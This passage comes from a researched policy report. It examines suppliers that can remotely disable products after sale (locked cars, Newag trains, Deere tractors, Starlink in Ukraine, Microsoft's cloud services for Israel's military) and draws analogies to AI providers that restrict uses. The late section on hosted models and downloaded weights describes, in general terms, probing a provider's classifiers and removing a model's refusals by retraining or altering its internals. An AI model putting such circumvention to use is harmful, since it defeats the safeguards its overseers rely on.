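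USASF had filed for bankruptcy and did not contest the lawsuit, so the court treated the allegations as admitted without a trial. But the company had already acknowledged the main figures to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that sued it. The total number of shutdowns is not public, so nobody can calculate an error rate.

In its final *Order* (2024), the court accepted an expert's estimates of $500 in harm for each wrongful shutdown and $100 for each day of false warnings. The shutdowns came to about $3.8 million and the warnings to $21.3 million. Most of this harm therefore came from threats to shut down cars that still worked. The court added a $10 million penalty, but USASF had ceased operations, and the borrowers had to compete with other creditors for compensation.

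People without authorization can also use a lender's lockout system. In 2010 more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or that their horns were sounding. Police arrested Omar Ramos-Lopez, a 20-year-old whom the dealer, Texas Auto Center, had fired, on a felony charge of breach of computer security. They said he had used a former colleague's password to log in to the online service that controlled the devices. Carlton (2010) reported in *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* that customers had missed work, lost pay and called tow trucks. The device maker told the trade magazine F&I and Showroom that its system had helped the authorities identify him.

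Kaner had warned in 1999 that a former employee could abuse a software vendor's shutdown function. The Austin case, as police described it, required no technical skill beyond knowing a password. Even customers who trust their supplier completely therefore have to worry about who else could use the shutdown function.

### The rules on disabling a car

Lenders who lock cars rely on the Uniform Commercial Code's breach-of-the-peace rule, as other secured creditors do. New York's version, *Secured Party's Right to Take Possession after Default*, lets the creditor "render equipment unusable". Official commentary on the code justifies this power by the cost of moving heavy equipment, but a family car is much easier to move. Supporters of the devices nevertheless argue that locking a car counts as rendering it unusable. Atta-Krah found no state court decision that had directly addressed the question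 by 2016.

States had meanwhile set different conditions, and several gave borrowers time to pay. Connecticut's statute gave borrowers much the same protection as section 816 of UCITA, including 15 days' notice. Colorado prohibited disabling where immediate injury was reasonably foreseeable, and made the lender liable for such injuries. Officials in Iowa advised lenders to wait 10 days for a default and another 20 for the borrower to correct it, a total of 30 days, while USASF waited five. Wisconsin's consumer office considered the devices dangerous and their use an improper repossession.

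Federal law has no specific rule on starter interrupts, but it prohibits unfair practices in consumer finance. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights, Issue 28, Fall 2022* (2022), examiners applied this test to companies that had activated devices in the cars of borrowers who were not behind on their payments. The borrowers could not avoid the injury because they had no control over the lender's systems. The Georgia court reached the same conclusion about USASF and found that any slight reduction in borrowing costs could not justify the practice.

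The prohibition still stands in 2026, but the CFPB, the agency behind these cases, has shrunk. Government auditors found that it had lost most of its employees, dropped cases and withdrawn nearly all its guidance, according to PYMNTS's *Government Auditors Outline Dramatic CFPB Downsizing in New Congressional Report* (2026). In August 2025 the bureau proposed to supervise fewer car lenders, and the Consumer Federation of America (2025) estimated that the number under supervision could fall by 90%. Covington's *Funding Haze and Deregulatory Pursuits* (2026) noted in January that the bureau had begun resuming some enforcement and supervision under new conditions.

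States can fill part of the gap. Mondaq's *Auto Loan Origination and Servicing* describes a December 2025 New York law that lets the attorney general sue companies over unfair or abusive acts. But a borrower whose car fails to start knows of only one error. Only an investigation established that USASF had made thousands, and fewer examinations make such patterns harder to find.

### From missed payments to forbidden uses

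A missed payment is easier to establish than a forbidden use of AI, yet USASF still made thousands of mistakes about payments. A borrower also knows that paying will end a lockout, but an AI customer that denied a forbidden use could not settle the matter that way. The Ugandan experiment measured how people respond to a clear rule and a penalty they can quickly reverse, and an uncertain accusation may not have the same effect.

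The borrowers also had few alternatives. When Fenix locked a household's only solar system, the household lost nearly all its value, so *λ* was close to 1. A government that can move to a rival AI model loses only the difference in value between the two models, plus the cost of moving. Suppose it values its current service at $100 million a year and the rival's at $90 million, and moving would cost $5 million. A shutdown would cost it $15 million in the first year. If the rival allowed the forbidden use, the government would have reason to give up that use only if it was worth less than $15 million.

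The borrowers also had little leverage over the lender. Subprime car buyers had few other ways to borrow, so they had to accept the dealer's terms, often within minutes. A dealer that disabled one car risked little beyond that customer's remaining payments. Neither the experiment nor the American cases involved a customer that could respond by canceling a large contract or changing the law.

The lock's effect on who takes the loan may carry over better to AI. It gave people who expected to default a reason to refuse the loan, and effective monitoring gives a customer planning a forbidden use a similar reason to avoid the provider. But Ugandan households that refused had few other sources of credit for school fees, while a government can often buy from another AI company. A strict provider may therefore keep its own models out of a forbidden use without preventing that use.

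## Locked tractors and trains: customers who broke the manufacturer's controls

Few car buyers with poor credit have the money or skill to get round a lockout device. Railway companies and farm businesses are better placed, because they own their machines, keep them for many years and can pay specialists to study the software inside. A Polish workshop did this with trains built by Newag, and American farmers found ways round the locks on Deere & Company's John Deere tractors. Critics accused both manufacturers of using software to win repair work. Preventing mass surveillance is a more respectable aim, but an AI provider whose model runs on a customer's hardware faces much the same technical problem.

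### Trains that would not start

Newag's Impuls is an electric passenger train that several Polish regions bought for local lines. In 2022 the regional railway of Lower Silesia sent some of its Impuls trains for overhaul to Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), an independent workshop. According to Railway Supply's *Hacker scandal involving Newag trains*, four of them failed after SPS worked on them. Railtarget reports that SPS tried to tow one of the failed trains out of the way with a working one, which also stopped once the two were coupled. Another Impuls failed in similar circumstances at a workshop in Szczecin.

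With more than half of the trains out of service, the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements. SPS faced penalties of several thousand złoty a day. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but no such system appeared in its 20,000 pages of documentation. SPS then hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers.

The researchers copied the software from the trains' control computers and worked out what it did. They reported finding code that locked the trains under conditions that varied from train to train. Some trains locked when GPS placed them at the sites of independent workshops. Radio Kraków's *Afera wokół firmy Newag nie cichnie* reported that this happened after 10 days there. Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts* mentions a check on the serial numbers of replacement parts, and Rollingstock World's *Newaggate antitrust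 and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case* mentions trains that failed after a million kilometres.

*Newag admits*, an article by Woźniak first published by the Polish outlet OKO.press, describes a train that locked itself on certain dates. It stopped working on 21 November each year, recovered on 1 December, stopped again on 21 December and recovered on 1 January. An independent workshop had been due to service it in November 2021. A rule that checked separately whether the day was at least 21 and the month at least 11 would produce exactly this pattern, and looks like a clumsy attempt to write "from 21 November onwards".

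A train's position, its idle time and the date are only indirect signs of a repair by a competitor, so a train that had stood still for some other reason could also trigger the locks. An AI provider has a similar difficulty when it tries to infer a customer's purpose from the text of a request.

Dragon Sector got most of the trains running by changing stored settings, which the control computers keep in a different kind of memory from their software. Changing the software would have meant certifying the new version before the train could legally carry passengers, so the researchers left the date-locked train as it was.

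### Newag's denials and lawsuits

Newag denies that it built any locks into its trains. Its spokesman told Woźniak in April 2024 that the source code contained no such function. The company also suggested that competitors had tampered with the software or that the hackers had introduced the faults themselves. Newag says in its white paper, *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), that it cannot answer for anomalies caused by unauthorised interference, and that public explanations of how to hack train controls endanger passengers.

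Newag undercuts part of this defence in its own copyright claim, where it states that Dragon Sector installed no modified software. If so, the researchers could not have added the locking code. Newag had a legal reason to say this. In the *Top System* case (C-13/20), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program (turn it back into a form people can read) to correct errors in it, even by disabling a function. Newag argues that the researchers changed a setting and repaired nothing, so they had no right to decompile the software. Woźniak, who is openly on the researchers' side, replies that nobody could have known which setting to change without understanding the program.

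He also points to a copyright infringement warning on the display in the driver's cab. It apparently came on when a train moved after standing idle for more than 21 days, and the locking code included the same 21-day condition. The displays run on a separate system from the controllers, so the same unusual number was in both systems. This evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard to explain if outsiders had added the locks. Poland's national computer emergency team also considered the researchers' conclusions credible.

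According to 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked*, Newag responded by demanding that the railways withdraw the repaired trains from service. It also asked the internal security agency to put under surveillance everyone who had attended Oh My Hack!, a conference where the researchers had presented their findings. In July 2024, Krechetov and Savenkova reported in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* that the company was suing SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw. At the first hearing, in August, the judge refused its request for a closed trial. About two years after the story broke, Techdirt counted two suits that together sought just over $3 million and named individual researchers as well as the workshop.

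Gizmodo's *How a Group of Train Hackers Exposed a Right to Repair* reported that the competition office had investigated Newag, and Rollingstock World reported that law enforcement had taken up the case. In March 2024 Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau began auditing a 2016 contract for 17 Newag trains in West Pomerania, according to its *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*. These accounts describe the start of the inquiries but not their outcome. The evidence for the locks is strong, but it does not establish who at Newag, if anyone, ordered them.

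Public buyers kept ordering Newag trains after the affair. In January 2026 the Lesser Poland region ordered seven more Impuls trains for 382.6 million złoty, according to Railway News' *Newag Secures PLN 382.6M Order For 7 EMUs From Lesser Poland* (2026). It was the third order under a September 2024 framework agreement, which came nine months after the researchers went public.

### How Deere tied repairs to its dealers

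A modern tractor depends on many small computers. When one detects a fault, the tractor may run at reduced power or stop, and a mechanic needs software to read the fault code and clear it. A new electronic part may also need "pairing", or programming the tractor to accept it. Deere makes the only software that can perform every electronic repair on its machines, and until recently it gave the full version only to authorised dealers. A farmer could fit the right part correctly and still have to wait for a dealer to pair it, sometimes in the middle of a harvest.

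Deere drew a legal distinction between the tractor and its software. In 2015 it told the US Copyright Office that buyers receive only an implied licence to use the software. Its 2016 licence agreement prohibited most modification and stopped farmers from claiming for lost crops or profits if the software failed. Farmers therefore bore much the same uninsured losses as the business customers whom McDonald had warned about software shutdowns.

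Some farmers used unauthorised copies of the dealer software and modified versions of the tractor's own programs. Vice magazine reported in 2017 that Americans were buying these from sellers in Eastern Europe through paid online forums. In 2022 a security researcher known as Sick Codes showed at the DEF CON hacking conference that someone with physical access could take full control of the touchscreen computer in certain Deere tractors.

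American law made such work risky even for an owner. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, bans breaking a software lock that protects a copyrighted work. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, and since 2015 one has covered the diagnosis, repair and lawful modification of land vehicles, including tractors. At first only owners could use it, but a 2018 revision let them hire someone to do the work. The Librarian renewed the exemption in 2021 and 2024, but cannot lift the act's separate ban on selling tools for breaking locks. A large farm business can employ a specialist to write the software, while a small farm that buys it from a forum deals with a seller who may be breaking the law.

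### The machines taken from Melitopol

In spring 2022 Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership. CNN reported the theft on 1 May, citing an unnamed local businessman. He said the thieves had moved some of the machines to Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away, where the combine harvesters would not start because someone had locked them remotely. The dealership had tracked the journey by GPS.

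The lock kept the thieves from using the harvesters, though it is unclear for how long. It did not return the machines to their owner, and CNN's source expected the thieves to still make some money by selling them for parts. He also said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock.

Many people celebrated the story, but some saw a threat in it. Deere's machines evidently had a kill switch, a way for a supplier to disable a product remotely after delivery. The writer and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow pointed out that anyone who broke into Deere's systems, or a government that pressured the company, could disable the machines on working farms, since the switch would work as well against a farmer in Iowa as against an occupying army in Chechnya.

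### Repair laws and the 2026 settlements

Deere first tried to settle the repair question by private agreement. In January 2023 it promised the American Farm Bureau Federation, the country's largest farm lobby, better access to repair tools. In return, the federation agreed not to support repair legislation. Colorado passed the first state repair law for farm equipment a few months later. Since January 2024 the law has required manufacturers to supply owners and independent mechanics with parts, software, tools and manuals. It does not let owners or mechanics permanently disable safety or emissions controls.

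In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, and the states of Illinois and Minnesota sued Deere. Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin joined the suit later. The complaint accused Deere of using its control of the software to gain an illegal monopoly over repairs, causing delays and higher costs. Farmers had brought a class action on similar grounds in 2022, and Deere agreed to settle it in April 2026. Arnold & Porter's *John Deere's $99 Million Settlement and the Right to Repair Landscape* (2026) describes a $99 million fund for people who had paid for dealer repairs to large equipment since January 2018, and a promise of ten years' access to repair resources. Deere stressed that there was "no finding of wrongdoing", according to Farm Policy News' *Deere Settles Class Action Right-to-Repair Lawsuit* (2026).

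That promise of access overlapped so much with what the FTC wanted that the judge asked whether the agency's case still had a purpose (Koenig, 2026, *'What're We Doing Here?' Judge Asks FTC After Deere Deal*). The FTC continued its case and announced its own settlement on 8 July. For ten years, Deere must offer farmers and independent repairers the same repair capabilities its dealers have, on fair and reasonable terms. The FTC lists clearing fault codes, pairing new parts and restarting a machine after an emissions-related shutdown among these capabilities. Dealers may not retaliate against customers who use the repair tools. Deere will also pay $1 million (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Deere Settles Lawsuit by FTC, States Over Equipment Repair Restrictions*).

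Under the terms, Deere has to share a new kind of repair tool only after more than half of its US dealers have it, so it could avoid sharing a tool indefinitely by limiting it to a smaller group of dealers. The order doesn't bind Deere until the judge signs it. The agency's case page, *Federal Trade Commission, Plaintiff v. Deere & Company, Defendant*, still listed the status as pending in late July 2026.

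### Safety, emissions and theft

Manufacturers say that locks protect people from badly repaired machines, which is plausible for a train or a combine harvester, but the evidence is thin. In a 2021 report to Congress on repair restrictions across consumer products, the FTC found "scant evidence" for manufacturers' justifications. The researchers in the Polish case respected the safety rules by leaving a train locked when unlocking it would have required uncertified software. If their findings are right, the locks did more damage than the repairs. 404 Media's *Poland* page summarises their claim to have found code that cut a train's power and disabled a compressor.

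The argument about emissions is stronger. In 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that owners and garages had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks in about a decade. Some people given full access to a tractor's software would probably do the same. But a manufacturer can let owners restart a tractor after an emissions fault without letting them remove the controls. The EPA told a farmers' union in 2023 that the Clean Air Act gave manufacturers no reason to withhold repair tools.

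Melitopol is the best evidence for the argument about theft. The theft there justifies an immobiliser, preferably one that the owner controls, but it is a weak argument for withholding diagnostic software from the person who bought the tractor. A lock against thieves only has to distinguish the owner from a stranger, and it can do that no matter who repairs the machine.

### What hosted models lack and downloaded weights share

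SPS's experts succeeded largely because they had the trains in the yard, where they could copy the software, study it for as long as they liked and test their ideas without Newag seeing any of it. A customer of a hosted AI model has no such copy to study, and every attempt to get round the classifiers reaches the provider as a request, which it may be able to log. If an attack works, the provider can change the classifier for all its customers at once. Skilled testers still found a serious gap in Anthropic's classifiers, but an attacker whom the provider notices may lose the account.

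A customer who downloads a model's weights is in the same position as the workshop and can experiment in private. Once one person has removed the refusals, others can copy the altered model, much as farmers passed round modified tractor software. A refusal is harder to isolate than a setting in a train's memory because training spreads it across many of the model's weights. Removing it usually means retraining the model or altering its internal calculations, which can make its answers worse. But most people who alter a model need no one's approval, whereas a railway needs a certificate before it can run modified software. In Poland, that requirement kept a train locked after the manufacturer's control had failed.

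Farmers won most through lawsuits. Unauthorised repair software was circulating by 2017, but Deere kept its full tools for dealers for years afterwards. It agreed to open them to everyone only after farmers, a federal agency and five states had sued it. A government that wants an AI provider to lift a restriction can similarly use litigation, legislation or its own contracts, and hosting the model does not protect the provider against these.

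## Starlink in Ukraine: a supplier limiting military use during a war

Starlink's use in Ukraine is the best-documented case of a private supplier controlling what an army does with its product. The service, owned by Elon Musk's American rocket company SpaceX, provides internet access through thousands of satellites in low orbit. SpaceX began sending terminals to Ukraine soon after Russia invaded in February 2022, and the country had received more than 50,000 by April 2025. Ukrainian troops use them to talk to one another, aim artillery and fly drones, so SpaceX can interrupt the army's communications in the middle of a battle. The service has been restricted several times since 2022, for different reasons and apparently on different people's orders.

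### How SpaceX can restrict a terminal

A Starlink terminal is a small satellite dish. Like a hosted AI model, it works only as long as the supplier allows.

SpaceX's crudest control over Starlink is by area. The network divides the ground into hexagonal cells, and SpaceX can turn coverage on or off in each one. If the front line runs through a cell, SpaceX can use this control alone only to serve both armies there or neither. SpaceX can control access more precisely by terminal, because each terminal has its own identifier and the network can accept one while refusing another beside it.

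SpaceX can also set a speed limit for terminals, since it can calculate a terminal's speed from its location data. A dish crossing a battlefield at 150 kilometres per hour is probably on a drone, but SpaceX cannot tell from the speed whether the drone is attacking a city or defending it.

Finally, each terminal belongs to an account with a service plan and a payer. SpaceX can exempt an account from a speed limit or suspend it for nonpayment. CNN reported that about 1,300 Ukrainian terminals went offline in October 2022 because of a funding problem. SpaceX had been charging $2,500 a month for each terminal, or $3.25 million in total.

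SpaceX can use these controls without reading any messages. An engineer who had volunteered in Ukraine told Euromaidan Press that the company "can trace everywhere these things are going" (*Can Starlink block Russian drones?*, 2026). But SpaceX has to infer a terminal's purpose from its position, speed and account, any of which can be misleading.

### Crimea, Kherson and the drone limits of 2023

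People often confuse three early episodes. In September 2022, Ukraine sent sea drones carrying explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014. The drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast (quoted in The Week, *Elon Musk used Starlink, which saved Ukraine, to thwart a Ukrainian attack*).

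Musk replied that SpaceX had never activated coverage in the area and that he had refused an emergency request to do so because he did not want to make the company complicit in an act of war. Isaacson then withdrew his claim that SpaceX had switched off coverage near Crimea. He wrote that the Ukrainians had only thought coverage reached that far, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*. Isaacson had first believed that Musk adopted the policy on the night of the attack, but Musk later told him it was already in force, Fortune (2023) reported. The evidence for when SpaceX adopted the policy is largely Musk's own word.

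Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that in late September 2022 Musk instructed a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut Starlink coverage in areas that Ukraine was trying to retake, including the southern region of Kherson and parts of Donetsk. Reuters published their accounts in a July 2025 investigation, which the Daily Asian Age reprinted as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). According to Reuters, staff deactivated at least 100 terminals, surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav as a result.

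SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not say what was wrong with it. The three sources agreed on the order, and people near the front independently described its effects. The claim about Beryslav is weaker, because it rests on two people's accounts and encirclements can fail for many reasons. Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and the city of Kherson, so the known harm was a delay. Reuters could not establish how long the outage lasted or how many deaths it caused.

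SpaceX announced the third restriction itself. On 8 February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had acted to stop Ukraine from controlling drones through Starlink, which was "never never meant to be weaponized", as Roulette (2023) reported in *SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink internet for drones*. According to Mezha, she declined to describe the measures but said that the agreement with Ukraine did not cover such use. Ukrainian forces continued to guide drones through Starlink for years despite the measures. SpaceX's objection evidently depended on the customer as well as the use, since the US Army was meanwhile using Starlink in experiments meant to help it fire on targets faster (Defense One, *Decrying Starlink's 'Weaponization,' SpaceX Cuts Support for Ukrainian Military*, 2023).

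### The argument from escalation

Musk feared that Ukrainian advances, or an attack on the fleet, could provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons. A former White House employee told Reuters that some senior American officials also took the Russian threats seriously. It is hard to argue that a supplier should do nothing if it believes its product is about to help start a nuclear war.

Later events count against the prediction but cannot disprove it. Ukrainian sea drones attacked Sevastopol on 29 October 2022, and Russia responded by suspending its part in a grain export deal. Russia lost the city of Kherson two weeks later and did not use nuclear weapons then either. A small risk of an enormous disaster could still have justified caution, but Musk had less access to intelligence than the governments involved and no duty to explain himself to any of them. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's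 president, argued that the refusal also led to deaths, because the surviving ships could go on firing missiles at Ukrainian cities.

SpaceX reportedly imposed the Kherson shutdown without warning, which made it more dangerous. Soldiers could not tell whether the cause was a technical fault, sabotage or a deliberate shutdown, and Pentagon officials had few explanations when Ukrainian officials called in a panic. With a warning, units could at least have switched to radio or postponed an advance. Refusing to extend coverage to Crimea was less disruptive in principle, because it did not take away a service that anyone already relied on. But this is only an advantage if the customer knows where the coverage ends.

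### Russian terminals and the whitelist of 2026

Starlink has never officially been on sale in Russia, but Russian troops used it too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes terminals that came through third countries under the names of front men. Russian units first used them for communications at the front, then began fitting them to drones on a large scale in late 2025. The Russian unit Rubikon used drones with live video to hit moving vehicles on the highway that supplies Ukraine's army in western Donbas, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). On 26 January 2026, a Starlink-connected drone circled over Kyiv for several hours.

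SpaceX and Ukraine responded in two steps. By 1 February the network was automatically blocking terminals that moved at the speed of a drone. Ukrainian forces kept their fast connections because they had access to Starshield, SpaceX's military service. Ukraine then introduced a "whitelist", and any terminal in the country that was not on it stopped working. Ukraine compiles the list and SpaceX blocks the other terminals (Khimich, 2026, *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*). Civilians could register at public service centres and businesses could register through a government website, while the armed forces used their own secure system, DELTA.

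Russian troops reported mass disruptions on 5 February. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said that the troops had "lost all control" and that assaults had stopped in many places. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said only that there were fewer attacks in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). The General Staff source's account is more believable, though both came from the Ukrainian side. The Russian complaints leave little doubt that the block worked at first.

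It also cut off Ukrainians. Many soldiers relied on terminals that they or volunteers had bought privately, and they lost their connection if their units had not submitted the terminals for registration in time. Some people who had registered also lost service because officials updated the list only once a day, a delay that could be dangerous for a soldier under fire. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence told users that it could restore a blocked terminal after verification. There is no public count of how many Ukrainian terminals lost service or for how long.

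Russia then turned to people inside Ukraine to register terminals for its forces. In July Ukraine's security service said it had detained a man in Dnipro who had registered more than 1,000, as 24 Канал reported in *СБУ разоблачила украинца, активировавшего 1000 терминалов Starlink для оккупантов* (2026). In October it detained an 18-year-old accused of trying to register another 148. A thousand terminals is few compared with the 50,000 Ukraine had received, but it could connect a thousand command posts. Khimich concludes that a service open to the public cannot reliably keep out hostile users. The whitelist still made access harder, since Russia now needed people in Ukraine who would risk long prison sentences.

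The list worked as well as it did because the Ukrainian government knew who its own soldiers were and wanted the enemy excluded. An AI provider could use the same method to keep unauthorized users off a system meant for one ministry. It would do little to prevent forbidden uses by the ministry itself, because the ministry would draw up the list.

### The Pentagon contract and Starshield

The American government's control over Starlink in Ukraine grew out of a dispute about money. In autumn 2022 SpaceX asked the Pentagon to take over the cost of the service. CNN reported that SpaceX had estimated this cost at nearly $400 million for the following year. The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it had signed a contract. According to The New York Times, the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they would work, so Musk no longer had sole control over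 where those terminals could be used.

SpaceX developed Starshield for governments, above all the US military, its biggest customer. The Pentagon has bought some dedicated satellites, but Starshield also depends on the ordinary Starlink network. Ravid (2026), in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*, writes that the US government controls Starshield and Ukraine uses it for offensive operations, while ordinary Starlink serves logistics, ground troops and defensive drones. This division is less clear in practice, because later limits on Starshield also affected interceptor drones.

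Ukraine gained some protection from Musk's personal decisions but became more exposed to Washington's. President Volodymyr Zelensky said his defence ministry had sought American approval, and more than $1 billion in funding, to use Starlink over Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*. The Ukrainian news site h.ua reports in *Обмеження Starlink в Україні* (2026) that Germany funds Ukraine's Starshield contract, which runs until April 2027. Germany may still have little say in how the service is used.

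### The slowdown of October 2026

On the night of 13 October 2026, Ukraine's Starshield terminals began losing their connection when they moved fast, and nobody had warned the army. The limit was about 160 kilometres per hour on the morning of 14 October. Meduza reported that it fell to between 60 and 80 on 15 October and then rose again, but a source in Ukraine's defence ministry put it at 160 that day. The Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities fly at roughly 180, so an interceptor that loses its link at 160 will struggle to catch one. Commanders reported lost drones and failed missions. Full service returned on 24 October, when the defence ministry measured stable connections above 400 kilometres per hour.

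Senators on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) later wrote that Russia had launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks during the restrictions and that American staff in Kyiv had struggled to reach shelters during air raids. The attack count shows how much was at stake, but does not measure how many drones got through because of the slowdown.

Nobody has publicly accepted responsibility for the order. Two American officials and a Western official told Reuters it came from inside the White House (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk gave it after discussing the matter with President Donald Trump (Reuters, *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine's military, WSJ reports*, 2026). Both reports could be true, since Musk may have given the order at the White House's request.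 Musk said any limits on Starshield were up to the US military or the president. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested SpaceX could impose them under its terms of service, and Trump denied making the decision.

Zelensky saw the slowdown as retaliation by Trump and Musk for his refusal to stop strikes on Russian oil refineries. American negotiators had complained about the strikes on 9 October, and Trump blamed the strikes for high energy prices before the midterm elections. The timing supports Zelensky's explanation but does not prove it. If he is right, someone put pressure on Ukraine with the same kind of speed limit that had protected it from Russian drones. The dispute over the refinery strikes was political, and nobody had to show that Ukraine had broken its contract.

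Congress has struggled to establish even who had the authority. Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, but his office replied that the Air Force was better placed to answer, according to EconoTimes' *Pentagon Watchdog Says Air Force Is Better Placed to Address Ukraine Inquiry* (2026). Ukraine reported new disruptions along the whole front on 12 November, and the next day senators told Musk to preserve his records. Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, warned that his committee could not fund "government systems that the government will not fully control", as Mollman (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute*. By 21 November Congress had not restricted any money.

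Himes's objection resembles the Pentagon's complaint that an AI supplier should have no veto over its operations. SpaceX can resist such pressure better than most suppliers because the government depends on it too. During a quarrel with Trump in 2025, when SpaceX held about $22 billion in federal contracts, Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He soon withdrew the threat, but NASA's lawyers had to consider whether it counted as notice to end a contract.

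### The search for alternatives

Governments had started looking for substitutes well before the slowdown. Poland's foreign minister said in March 2025 that his country was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's Starlink service and would look elsewhere if SpaceX proved unreliable. Musk answered that there was no substitute, which was largely true at the time. Germany was paying for Ukraine to use OneWeb, a network owned by the French company Eutelsat, but Ukraine had fewer than 1,000 OneWeb terminals in April 2025. The European Union's planned network, IRIS², was not due to enter full service until around 2030.

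Russia has drawn a similar lesson from losing access and is building its own network, Rassvet, partly for the command vehicles of its Iskander missiles. Katola (2026), in *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off*, reports that Ukraine has identified 49 Russian and Belarusian companies involved, 23 of which face no sanctions from Ukraine's allies.

A rival satellite network takes years and billions of dollars to build, so Ukraine had little choice but to negotiate in October while its drones lost their connections. An army that objects to an AI company's limits can usually switch to a rival much sooner.

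## Microsoft, Google and Amazon as cloud suppliers to the Israeli military

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud services of a unit in Israel's defence ministry after journalists reported that military intelligence was using them for mass surveillance. Microsoft was enforcing its own terms, not complying with sanctions as it has in other cases. The Israeli military had other suppliers to turn to, and the customer had already moved its data, possibly to Amazon, before the services were disabled. Amazon and Google also supply the Israeli government, under a contract that reportedly forbids them to cut off services as Microsoft did.

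All three companies rent out storage and computing power in their own data centres. Microsoft's service is called Azure. Like the host of an AI model, a cloud provider runs the machines and can cut off a customer's access, but it usually promises not to look at what the customer stores on them.

### The stored phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published a joint investigation of Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency. They interviewed 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

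Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of only tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and by early 2022 engineers from both organisations were designing a separate area of Azure for the unit. Sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour". Three of them said officers had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. Others said the system had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks.

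The leaked documents suggested that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. They did not show how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* summarised a later report that put the surveillance data at up to 8,000 terabytes.

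Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended only 10 minutes of the meeting, and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military said that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own announcement seven weeks later.

### Why the first review found no breach

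Microsoft had already investigated once. According to Fortune, the Associated Press reported in early 2025 that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. Microsoft (2025) reported on 15 May that the reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people.

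In the same statement, Microsoft admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or the cloud services that Israel bought from other companies. Neither limitation explains the mistake, because the recordings were in Microsoft's own data centres.

One likely reason is that the first review tested vaguer allegations. The Guardian's report named a unit, a type of file and the country where the files were stored, and Microsoft acknowledged that these claims were more precise. The first review also relied heavily on employees' accounts. Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF's use* cites people familiar with the later internal investigation, who said that staff in Tel Aviv had felt torn between their duties to the company and their support for the military. Some of those managing projects with Unit 8200 had served in it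 or were still reservists.

An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the unit never formally explained the project to Microsoft's Israeli executives, but that they could easily have guessed what it was. The unit had told them that it was out of server space and that the files were audio. Secrecy rules may also have kept information from reaching headquarters, because an employee with a security clearance may learn things about a customer that the law forbids sharing with a manager abroad. Microsoft later promised to re-examine how it handles security clearances outside the United States.

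### Reaching a finding without reading the data

Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August 2025 and gave it to the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account and had disabled a set of services to a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

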